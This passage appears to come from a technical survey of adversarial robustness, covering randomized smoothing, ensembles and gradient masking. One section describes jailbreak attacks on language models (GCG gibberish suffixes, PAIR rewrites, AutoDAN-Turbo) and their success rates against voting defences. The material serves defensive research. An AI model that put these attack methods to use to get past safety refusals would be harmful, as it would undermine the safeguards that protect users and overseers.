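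In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the effect of the alterations from the effect of the vote. They studied a defence with a pool of 72 alterations and a separate classifier trained on each. Flips, shifts and quarter turns are reversible, so they leave the perturbation intact. Perturbations built against one classifier trained on a reversible alteration transferred to the others about 60% of the time, and on average they cut the accuracy of the whole group to 33%. Groups that used irreversible alterations, such as JPEG compression and median filters, which destroy information, kept an accuracy of around 50%, and adding more classifiers made little difference. Part of this advantage may be an artefact, because Liao and colleagues couldn't carry a perturbation back through an irreversible alteration and so attacked these groups only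 with transferred perturbations.

### Noise and a certificate

Random noise is the one alteration for which the defender can prove how large a perturbation it absorbs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the exact limit. Their version of randomized smoothing has three steps:

1. Take the usual vote over noisy copies, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every colour value.
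2. From the votes, compute p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class.
3. If p is above one half, certify that no perturbation with an ℓ₂ size below R changes the answer, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point where a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve lies to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28. With noise of 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

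The formula comes from considering only the direction in which the attacker pushes the image. In that direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. The classifier gets 90% of the noisy copies right, and the worst case for the defender is that the 10% it gets wrong all lie at the far end of the curve, beyond 0.64. A push of 0.3 then lowers the share of correct copies from 90% to 75%. A push of 0.64 moves the centre of the curve onto that boundary and lowers the share to 50%, and a push of 1 lowers it to 24%. For any other classifier that gets 90% of the copies right, the share falls no faster. The proof therefore needs no assumption about how the classifier works, and the defender can use a network of any size.

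The formula also assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival class. If they are spread over several, the true radius is larger.

A radius of 0.64 is small. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change of ℓ₂ size 1 can shift a thousand pixels by 8 of their 255 steps. Moving all 150,000 colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel image by one step, about as faint a change as in the panda attack, produces a change of ℓ₂ size 1.5. Moving them all by 8 steps, the usual ℓ∞ budget, produces one of size 12. These certificates therefore cover few attacks that spread a faint change over a whole large image.

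The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. At σ = 0.5, its total ℓ₂ size in such an image is about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius. A classifier trained only on clean images often mislabels images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones.

### How many copies?

The defender never knows the true probability and has to estimate it from a finite number of copies. Suppose all n copies get the same class. At 99.9% confidence, the defender can conclude only that the probability is at least 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius however robust the classifier really is. With noise of 0.5, the caps are:

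| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on the probability | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Even a unanimous vote over ten copies certifies practically nothing. Going from 100 copies to 100,000 takes a thousand times as much computation, but the largest perturbation the vote can be certified to withstand grows only by a factor of about two and a half.

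Extra copies help even less when the copies disagree. If 90% of them vote for the leading class, the certified radius is about 0.38 with 100 copies and 0.63 with 100,000, and it cannot exceed 0.64 however many copies are used. As in the Gaussian example, more data reduces the uncertainty but doesn't change the attacker's shift.

Certifying is slow for this reason. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet (everyday photographs in a thousand classes). Answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The system then declined to answer on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this by pushing an image close to an even vote, which makes the system abstain most of the time even though the perturbation stays inside the radius. (Fresh noise also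 gives anyone who resubmits an image a new draw, which matters for repeated attempts.)

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at a given radius has improved a good deal on ImageNet. The 2025 column below comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which uses a diffusion model (the kind of network behind image generators) to clean each noisy copy before classification.

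| ℓ₂ radius | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | no figure | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 0% |

The drop from 56% to zero probably comes from the cap on the radius rather than a sudden weakness, since noise of 0.5 is too low to certify a radius of 2 even when the votes on all 100,000 copies agree. The 2019 column avoids the drop because Cohen and colleagues picked the best noise level for each radius. Their classifier for radius 3 used noise of 1.0 and got only 44% of unattacked images right, compared with 67% for the classifier that used noise of 0.25.

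It has been hard to avoid a trade-off in which low noise gives high accuracy but small certified radii, and high noise gives larger radii but lower accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image. An attacker could therefore perturb the image so that the system picks a bad noise level. The paper proves that the certificate still holds if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified region, and it uses a second smoothed classifier to choose the level and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their chances of error add up. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9% at radius 0.5, 17% at 1.0 and 9% at 1.5. The method needs about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

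*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still concludes that smoothing "can only certify against small attacks" and that it lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs. For attacks within the certified size, the certificate holds whatever the attacker tries, a guarantee that no other defence in this section offers.

### Voting over misspelt prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *SmoothLLM*. They mainly targeted GCG, an attack that searches for a gibberish suffix that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Finding one suffix takes about 256,000 queries. Randomly changing a tenth of its characters could reduce its success rate from 98% on the model Vicuna, or 51% on Llama 2, to below 1%.

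The defence makes several copies of the prompt, up to about 20, and changes a fixed percentage of characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is harmful. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, it returns one of the harmless ones.

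With replaced characters and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies cut it from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. (With two copies, "more than half" means both, so this is closer to letting either copy object than to a majority vote.)

Robey and colleagues also derive a certificate, which assumes that the attack suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. Attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of such a prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the suffix fails after 8 changes, the attack fails on a single copy about 78% of the time and against a vote over ten copies about 99% of the time. If the suffix fails only after 12 changes, those rates drop to 9% and about 0.1%. Voting makes the more likely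 single-copy outcome even more likely, so it helps an attacker who finds a suffix that survives slightly more changes.

Real suffixes don't have a sharp breaking point either. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) measured how often attacks still worked after k changed characters. For GCG on Llama 2 with replaced characters, the success rate followed the curve

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

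which falls to 5% at about six changes and levels off at 1.3% without reaching zero. They replace the original assumption with a softer one, that a suffix with at least k changes still works with probability at most ε. For k = 6 and ε = 0.05, they recommend ten copies to stop 95% of attacks. By the same formula two copies would already do, so nearly all of the protection comes from the fragility of the suffix.

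The certificates for prompts still depend on the attack, because they cover only suffixes as fragile as the ones tested. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also explicitly assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. Cohen and colleagues instead estimate p on the input they receive, and their certificate covers every perturbation up to a certain size.

Many attacks have no fragile part that a few typos would break. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the harmful request as plausible prose until the target complies, and typos don't hide the meaning of that prose. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) retested the voting defence on attacks including PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies. They also tested a perplexity filter, a single check that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. The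 table gives the success rates, in percent, of attacks built on the undefended model.

| Model and attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Vote over misspelt copies | Vote over misspelt, then rewritten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 95.2 | 0 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, GCG | 19.4 | 0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna, PAIR | 98 | 96 | 52 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 56 | 42 | 34 | 12 |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo | 80 | 80 | 52 | 38 |

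Voting did worse against GCG than it had in the original study, and a filter that checks the prompt once did better than voting. GCG is a poor test of voting because almost any defense that rejects gibberish will stop it. Against PAIR, voting roughly halved the success rate on Vicuna, but half of the attacks still succeeded.

The voting defence also makes models less useful to honest users. The share of test instructions that Vicuna followed correctly fell from 38% to 20% with the defence, and that of Qwen2.5 fell from 62% to 31%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) explains that character changes can damage a prompt too badly for the model to understand, and proposes alterations that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases. Lin and colleagues combine the two methods, with results in the last column of the table. They first scramble each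 copy and then have it spell-checked, summarised, translated or paraphrased. With this combination, Vicuna followed 37% of instructions correctly, almost as many as without a defence.

The word "guaranteed" in Lin and colleagues' title overstates their result. Their theorem says that a vote over ten copies will refuse at least 95% of the time if each copy draws a refusal with probability 0.89 (an exact calculation requires only about 0.70). It can't show that the probability will stay that high under a new attack. The defense also used a small network, trained partly on jailbreaks, to choose the rewriting method for each prompt. When the method was chosen at random instead, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was 36% rather than 20%.

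Neither team attacked its own defence very hard. Robey and colleagues ran an adaptive version of GCG against a smoother stand-in for their system and found it no stronger than the ordinary version. Lin and colleagues adapted only PAIR, raising its success rate on Vicuna from 52% to 60% against the plain vote and from 20% to 22% against their own method. Nasr and colleagues broke many language-model defences with adaptive attacks, so such small increases are weak evidence that a defence is sound.

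### Ensemble everything everywhere

The image defence that Zhang and colleagues broke is an example of the same problem. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took inspiration for this defence from the eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and so never judges an object from one still picture. They made four versions of each small CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels square, added noise, shifted each version by up to three pixels, and slightly changed the contrast and colour. They scaled them all to full size and stacked them into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. The network judges the whole stack at once, so the copies don't vote.

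The votes come from the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the features in its intermediate layers still look mostly like a dog. They gave these layers their own small classifiers and combined the predictions with CrossMax. This rule is based on auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that one very high bid can't set the price.

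Suppose five layers score "dog" and "car". Four of them give dog 0 and car −3, while the attack has pushed the fifth to dog −20 and car 0. The average is −4 for dog and −2.4 for car, so one fooled layer changes the answer to "car". CrossMax first shifts each layer's scores so that its highest-scoring class gets 0, then shifts each class's scores so that its best score across the layers is 0. Neither step changes the scores here. It then takes the third-highest score for each class, which is 0 for dog and −3 for car, so the answer is "dog" and the attacker has to fool three layers to change it.

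That defence is weaker than it would be if the layers were independent, because they all process the same perturbed image and the later ones work from the output of the earlier ones. The dog-like features also came from attacks that targeted the network's final answer and were not designed to disturb the other layers.

The reported robust accuracy against AutoAttack was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255. This was close to or above the best existing defences, without any training on attacked images. Zhang and colleagues measured 62% and 48% with the released code, and their adaptive attacks then cut these figures to 11% and 14%.

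### Gradient masking

The higher figures came from gradient masking. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, or slope, of the classifier's error, and this gradient no longer pointed towards the nearest adversarial example.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the jagged error surface over a flat slice through the space of images, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example. When they held the random noise and shifts fixed, the surface became much smoother but still had a dip where an attack could get stuck. The CrossMax rule also obstructs attacks because it passes on only the third-highest score for each class. At any moment, a small change in most of the other scores has no effect on the output, so it gives the attacker no slope to follow.

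The plain average that Zhang and colleagues put in place of CrossMax removed this obstacle. For the randomness they used expectation over transformation, which replaces the error on one random draw with the average over many:

(1/m) · Σ (i = 1 to m) J(θ, tᵢ(x + δ), y)

Here δ is the perturbation, each tᵢ is one random draw of the noise, shifts and colour changes, and J is the error as before. The attacker averages the slopes computed for each draw. With m draws, the random part of the average slope is divided by √m, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth. Smoothing also averages over noise, but to steady the answer. Attacks on this defence improved steadily up to about 100 draws, but not consistently after that.

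Running a standard attack for longer also helped, even on the unmodified system. With 500 steps, it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54%, compared with 62% under AutoAttack. A second attack, which starts with three times the permitted perturbation and gradually shrinks it to the limit, lowered accuracy to 14%. Accuracy was lowest when an image counted as lost if either of the two main attacks succeeded, at 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from 100 test images, so they could easily be off by a few points.

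Fort found a bug in the evaluators' attack code. The code ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's limit of 8/255 from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so after k attacks a perturbation could be k times the limit. For the corrected version, the evaluators saved the finished images to disk and ran the defence on them in a separate program.

Gradient masking can't inflate a certified radius in the same way, because the radius comes from the votes on noisy copies and doesn't depend on any attack.

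### One view, two views, thirty-two

A more recent experiment seems to show directly that more copies help. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, defend CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to short descriptions. Their system makes random variations of the image, gives more weight to those whose features agree with their nearest neighbours, and averages the scores. On photographs of textures, at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy depended on the number of variations as follows:

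| Variations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 10.3% | 19.4% | 47.2% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 47.3% |

The jump between two and four copies may be due as much to the rule as to the number of copies. By default, the rule compares each copy with its four closest neighbours (itself included), so it can't work as designed with fewer than four. Extra copies beyond four add nothing.

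The choice of attack matters more. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system, and they explain how the gradient passes through the aggregation rule, so the attack did target that rule. But for this table they used a plain 100-step attack that didn't average over the random variations. In a separate test, they averaged over only four draws per step at a budget of 1/255, and robust accuracy on the texture photographs was 19.3%.

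Both tests seem to use the same kind of trained model. If so, the two results can't both be close to the truth. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so the system can't be more robust at the larger budget, and its true robust accuracy there is at most about 19%. The 47% would then mostly reflect how far the plain attack fell short. Four draws are also few compared with the hundred that Zhang and colleagues needed. Running the plain attack eight times instead of once, with restarts, lowered robust accuracy at 1/255 from 57.6% to 37.8%. The rise from 10% to 47% could come from images that are harder to fool or from slopes that are harder to follow. Finding out which would require an attack that averages over the variations at every row of the table.

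## Are several models harder to fool than one?

An ensemble gives the same input to several models, so the attacker has to find one perturbation that works on enough of them. Researchers tried this on spam filters before deep learning. They trained many simple filters on different random parts of the data and averaged the results, hoping the combined filter wouldn't depend too heavily on a few words.

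Suppose a spam email contains four telltale words, and a filter blocks any email that scores above 1.5. If the filter gives one of these words a weight of 4 and ignores the others, the spammer only has to remove that word. Averaging four such filters, each relying on a different word, gives every word a weight of 1, so the spammer has to remove three. But the total weight is still 4, so if the spammer could weaken the signal from every word by a tenth, the score would fall by 0.4 with either the single filter or the average. In this example, averaging helps against an attacker who can change a few features, but not against one who can change all of them slightly, as attacks on images are usually allowed to do.

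### Why one perturbation fools several models

Models trained on similar data tend to learn similar weaknesses, so perturbations transfer between them. *PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers on a picture of a frog. Two of them differed only in their random starting weights, and their gradients pointed in almost the same direction, so a change that increased one classifier's error would increase the other's too. The third classifier, about as accurate but trained to be different, had a gradient that pointed in a clearly different direction.

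The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine c of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. With two linear classifiers, a perturbation of ℓ₂ size ε aimed at the first moves the image only cε towards the decision boundary of the second. If the image lies at an ℓ₂ distance of 1 from each boundary, the best perturbation for fooling both classifiers points midway between the two gradients and must have a size of at least √(2/(1 + c)).

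| Cosine between the gradients | Size needed to fool one | Size needed to fool both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | impossible |

If two classifiers' gradients have a cosine of 0.5 and the attacker's budget is 1.2, a perturbation aimed at one classifier moves the image only 0.6 towards the other's boundary, so it doesn't transfer. An attacker who aims at both classifiers at once can fool both within the same budget. Low transfer between the members therefore doesn't prove that an ensemble is hard to fool. Even when the gradients of k classifiers are all at right angles, fooling all of them takes a perturbation only √k times as large as fooling one.

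The way real, nonlinear networks are trained affects how many weaknesses they share. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimate how many different perturbations of one image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models. They search for a perturbation that fools as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. A better search might reach the same share with fewer perturbations, so the estimate is an upper bound.

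Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on three pools of classifiers for handwritten digits. One pool varied only the starting weights, another also varied the training data and procedure, and the most diverse pool mixed different types of network as well. At a budget of 0.05, the most diverse pool took substantially more perturbations to fool than the others. They then trained 20 diverse classifiers further on 240,000 images labelled by a single network. Afterwards the attacker needed clearly fewer perturbations to fool 85% of the pool. Each classifier was about as easy to fool as before, so testing them separately would miss this change. The researchers found a similar loss of diversity in language models trained on the outputs of one stronger model.

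A majority vote can fail even when the models are diverse, because the attacker needs only one perturbation that makes just over half of them give the same wrong answer.

Attackers who can't see the target's weights can also use ensembles, building a perturbation on several stand-in models at once, for example by averaging the models' scores or errors. According to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), this consistently works better than using one stand-in against convolutional networks, but results against transformers vary more. Variants of one model usually work less well as stand-ins because they are too similar.

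### Combinations of weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each, and measured the average ℓ₂ size of the successful perturbations.

The first combination, feature squeezing, classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a copy smoothed with a median filter. It rejects the image if the three sets of predicted probabilities differ too much. Reducing the colours should erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should erase large changes to a few. Its designers reported a detection accuracy of 99.74% on handwritten digits against attacks that were not designed to evade the defence.

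Another combination, called specialists+1, uses 21 classifiers to recognize the ten digits. One handles all ten, and each of the others handles a subset based on which digits attacks tend to confuse. The designers expected that an attack could not fool all the relevant classifiers at once, so the system can treat disagreement among them as a sign of an attack.

He et al. built the last combination themselves from three published detectors of adversarial images. It rejected an image if any detector flagged it. To fool all three, they repeatedly altered the image to lower whichever detector's suspicion score was highest.

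| Combination | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists+1, digits | 1.38 | not used | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not used | 0.18 |

The attacks beat the feature squeezing and specialist systems on every image tested. The attacker had to make larger changes than against an undefended classifier, but He and colleagues still considered the changes small, and those on CIFAR-10 imperceptible. The 81% increase in the size of the changes for the specialists may overstate their benefit, because the attack on them had to produce a particular wrong digit, while the attack on the undefended classifier seems to have been free to produce any wrong digit.

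On CIFAR-10, the attack beat full feature squeezing with a smaller perturbation than it needed to beat colour reduction alone. This is probably a limit of the attack rather than a real weakness of the combination. An image whose three versions all get similar wrong answers will nearly always fool colour reduction by itself, so a better search should have found a smaller perturbation against colour reduction too.

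He and colleagues also measured how often a perturbation made against one of the three detectors fooled the others. Each detector is named after its first author.

| Made against | Fools Gong's | Fools Metzen's | Fools Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

An attack designed to fool Gong's, Metzen's and Feinman's detectors all at once succeeded with a perturbation of 0.18. Feinman's detector adds almost nothing to the other two, because an attack that gets past either of them nearly always gets past it as well. Gong's and Metzen's detectors overlap less, with only about half of the attacks that fool one also fooling the other.

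### Training the members to differ

If similar gradients help the attacker, a defender can try to make the members' gradients different during training. Alam and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

γ₁ · (sum of the members' errors) + γ₂ · (sum of the gradient similarities of all pairs)

Alam and colleagues compute the similarity between models at every hidden layer, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between accuracy and diversity. The penalty has to be summed over every pair of models, because two models without a penalty between them would drift towards the same decision boundaries. They report that their ensembles resist transferred attacks better than earlier ensembles do.

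*Learning from Peers* (2025) describes several other ways to make the members more diverse. Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP) encourages variety in the members' predictions for classes other than their first choice. For example, if all the members predict "dog", one might have "car" as its second choice and another "ship", so a push towards "car" helps the attacker with only one of them. Gradient Alignment Loss is designed to shrink the set of perturbations that work on several members, and DVERGE is designed to give each member different fragile features.

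Stronger attacks removed many of the reported gains. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the ADP ensemble to zero. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested ADP and eight other recent defences against an attacker who can't see the weights, but who sends images to the system, trains a substitute model on its answers, and builds perturbations on that substitute. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. Three of the nine use several models, so at least one of them was among the seven.

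An ensemble whose networks resist attacks made against one another can still be fooled by an attack on all of them together. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested three CIFAR-10 networks trained with DVERGE, a method meant to keep attacks from transferring between networks. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the perturbations had been made against one of the others. When the perturbations were made against all three together, at a budget of 8/255, a network picked at random from the three was right only 14.9% of the time on average.

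An average accuracy of 14.9% means that each perturbation fooled about 2.6 of the three networks on average. At least two of the three must have been wrong on at least 78% of the images to produce that average, so the correct label could have won a majority on at most 22%. The networks shared many weaknesses that the perturbations made for single networks hadn't exploited.

### Two networks or one large one

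The most reliable way to make a single network more robust is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) tested whether it is better to use extra computation to add a second network or to make one network larger. Using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, they compared the averaged predictions of two networks with the predictions of one network that had about as many weights as the pair.

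| System | Accuracy without an attack | After 500 attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 95% | 4% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 95% | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 84% | 44% |
| One double-size network, adversarial training | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | no figure | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one | 87% | 52% |

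Two ordinary networks are no harder to fool than one, but it takes a long attack to show this. After 20 steps, the pair still had 38% accuracy and the single network only 9%. With adversarial training, the pair did five points better than a single network twice the size, but only when the training attacks targeted the pair as a whole. Two networks trained separately did no better than the larger network.

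Joint training also produces members that depend on each other. In an ensemble of four, robust accuracy was 24 to 44% for the individual members and about 50% for the full ensemble. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member may be more confident on the images where it is robust, which would give it more influence on the average for those images, but they didn't test this. Accuracy after 20 attack steps was 52% with two networks and 52 to 53% with four, so the larger ensemble brought no clear gain in robustness.

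Later results are less favourable to ensembles. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined MRBoost, a method that trains networks one after another and averages them. MRBoost beats a single network of the same type, but it has to run every member on every image. Their measurements allow a comparison with larger single networks that need about as much computation:

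| System, all adversarially trained | Operations per image | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-20 networks, averaged | 324 million | 77.0% | 46.3% |
| One MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 79.0% | 46.2% |
| Four MobileNetV1 networks, averaged | 1.2 billion | 80.1% | 49.4% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 81.0% | 48.7% |

The single networks and the boosted ensembles differ by less than one percentage point in robust accuracy, and the single networks are slightly more accurate on ordinary images. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that boosted ensembles are obsolete for anyone who wants both robustness and efficiency.

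The two findings can both be true. Grefenstette and colleagues started with a very wide network, and widening it further gained only three points, so the large single network was a weak competitor to the ensemble. The single networks in the later comparison may be strong partly because their design differs from that of the ensemble members. An ensemble's advantage at equal computation seems to depend mostly on how well the defender could have used that computation in one network.

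### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Recent ensembles are hard to rank because researchers test them differently. *Learning from Peers* proposes training an ensemble's members collaboratively. It identifies the main aims of current work as making the members' outputs more varied and attacks less likely to transfer between them, which were also the aims in 2019.

Making each model in an ensemble more robust can conflict with keeping the models different from one another. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) studies ensembles of networks with a low Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change for a given change in its input. Lowering this constant made each network more robust but also made the networks more alike, so perturbations transferred between them more often and combining them helped less. The paper proposes a training method, LOTOS, that makes the networks more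 diverse again and improves the ensemble's resistance to black-box attacks.

A mixed ensemble can also be more accurate than a single model on ordinary images but easier to fool. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacks a range of defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with perturbations built on one stand-in model, CLIP. The ensemble MixedNUTS classified 95.2% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.0% and 89.7% for two robust single networks, HYDRA and APL. But the attack succeeded against MixedNUTS 30.4% of the time, about twice as often as against HYDRA (16.0%) or APL (14.7%). MixedNUTS also classified fewer of the attacked images correctly, 59.2% compared with about 63% for the single networks.

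The guarantees of certified ensembles don't depend on a particular attack. *CEAR* (2026) combines diverse networks, adds noise and compares two aggregation rules. One is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs. A single extreme output can't shift it as far as it can shift an average. The other rule gives the members fixed weights. The median certified more images when the ensemble was confident and the perturbation was small, while fixed weights did better for larger perturbations and less confident predictions. *CEAR* reports larger certified radii than earlier ensembles.

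### Drawing one member at random

A defender can also keep several models and pick one at random for each input. This takes only as much computation as a single model. An attacker may know all the models and the odds of each, but has to choose the perturbation before the draw. (The attacker can also resubmit the image and hope for a different draw.)

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when choosing at random between two classifiers helps. They define a classifier's adversarial risk as the share of cases it gets wrong under the best possible attack, so a risk of 0.50 corresponds to a robust accuracy of 50%. For a random choice between classifiers, the risk is the average chance of an error when the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image.

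Let η₁ and η₂ be the two classifiers' risks, and p the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single perturbation that fools both. The theorem states that a random draw beats the better classifier if and only if

p > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case the best odds are 50:50, and the risk is

½ (η₁ + η₂ − p)

Suppose the risks are 0.50 and 0.52 and p is 0.10. The images might divide as follows:

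| The attacker can fool | Share of images | Chance of an error with a 50:50 draw |
|---|---|---|
| both classifiers with one perturbation | 35% | 100% |
| either classifier, but not both at once | 10% | 50% |
| only the first | 5% | 50% |
| only the second | 7% | 50% |
| neither | 43% | 0% |

The risk of the random draw is 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.035 = 0.46, compared with 0.50 for the better classifier. If p were only 0.01, the risk of the random draw would be 0.505, so the defender should always use the better classifier.

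The gain comes entirely from the images in the second row, where the attacker has to target one classifier and fails half the time because the other is drawn. On images where only one classifier is vulnerable, drawing at random only gives the average of the two classifiers' results.

The defender can always get the lowest risk either by choosing between the classifiers at 50:50 odds or by using the same one every time. This is because the attacker targets the more likely classifier on the images in the second row, so if the defender picks the first classifier 70% of the time, the attack succeeds 70% of the time. On all other images, the risk changes in direct proportion to the odds.

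The potential gain grows with the number of classifiers. Choosing among them at random cannot bring the risk below the smallest value of ηₖ/k, where ηₖ is the k-th lowest risk among the classifiers. Five classifiers with a risk of 0.50 each could in theory bring the risk down to 0.10, but only if no single perturbation could fool two of them. Real ensembles stay far from this limit because attacks transfer between classifiers.

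### When the average is worse than its worst member

Choosing a classifier at random from an ensemble can't carry a higher risk than always using the worst classifier in it. For each image, the attacker has to use the same perturbation against every classifier, which can't do more damage on average than using the best perturbation against each one. The risk of the random choice is therefore at most the average of the individual risks, weighted by each classifier's probability of being chosen, and that average can't exceed the highest individual risk.

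Averaging the classifiers' scores has no such guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove this with two classifiers that each look at two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answer "class 1" if their score isn't negative:

- classifier A: x₁ + x₂
- classifier B: x₁ − x₂

Both test points belong to class 1.

| Point (x₁, x₂) | Score from A | Score from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −1 |

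Each classifier gets one of the two points right and keeps it right under any perturbation with an ℓ₂ size below about 0.7. If the points are equally common, both classifiers have a risk of 0.5. Averaging their scores gives the wrong answer on both points, even without an attack, because the wrong classifier always has the larger score. The average therefore has a risk of 1, while drawing a classifier at random would give a risk of 0.5.

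The example shows only that averaging can fail. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that averaged ensembles aren't inherently more vulnerable than a single network, and in their experiments the averaged networks were more robust.

### A randomized defence that failed

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a randomized ensemble called boosted adversarial training. They trained one network adversarially and a second on perturbations made only against the first, then chose between them at random, picking the first about 90% of the time. This seemed to raise robust accuracy by around 15 percentage points without extra computation per image.

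The test used an adaptive attack that followed the gradient of the average error over both networks. Averaging over random draws was the right way to attack the noisy system in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, but it can fail when there are only a few very different networks. Suppose a system picks at random between two linear classifiers whose gradients are at right angles. Each decision boundary is at distance 1 from the image, and the attacker can move the image by up to 1.2. Moving straight towards one boundary fools that classifier, so the attack succeeds on half the draws. Moving along the average gradient brings the image only 0.85 closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier. The measured robustness would then be 100%, when the true figure is 50%.

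Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC, takes each network in turn, estimates the direction and distance to its nearest decision boundary, and adjusts the perturbation to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't rise. For two ResNet-20 networks trained by Pinot's method, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 61.1% under the older attack but 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone had 45.7%. On all five network types tested, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower than its first network's at the same budget.

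The attacker could fool the second network on practically every image, so its risk was close to 1, compared with 0.54 for the first. Under the theorem, a random draw would therefore have helped only if p had been above 0.46, but the first network was vulnerable on only 54% of images. The measured accuracy is also close to the 41.1% (90% of 45.7%) expected if the second network contributed nothing.

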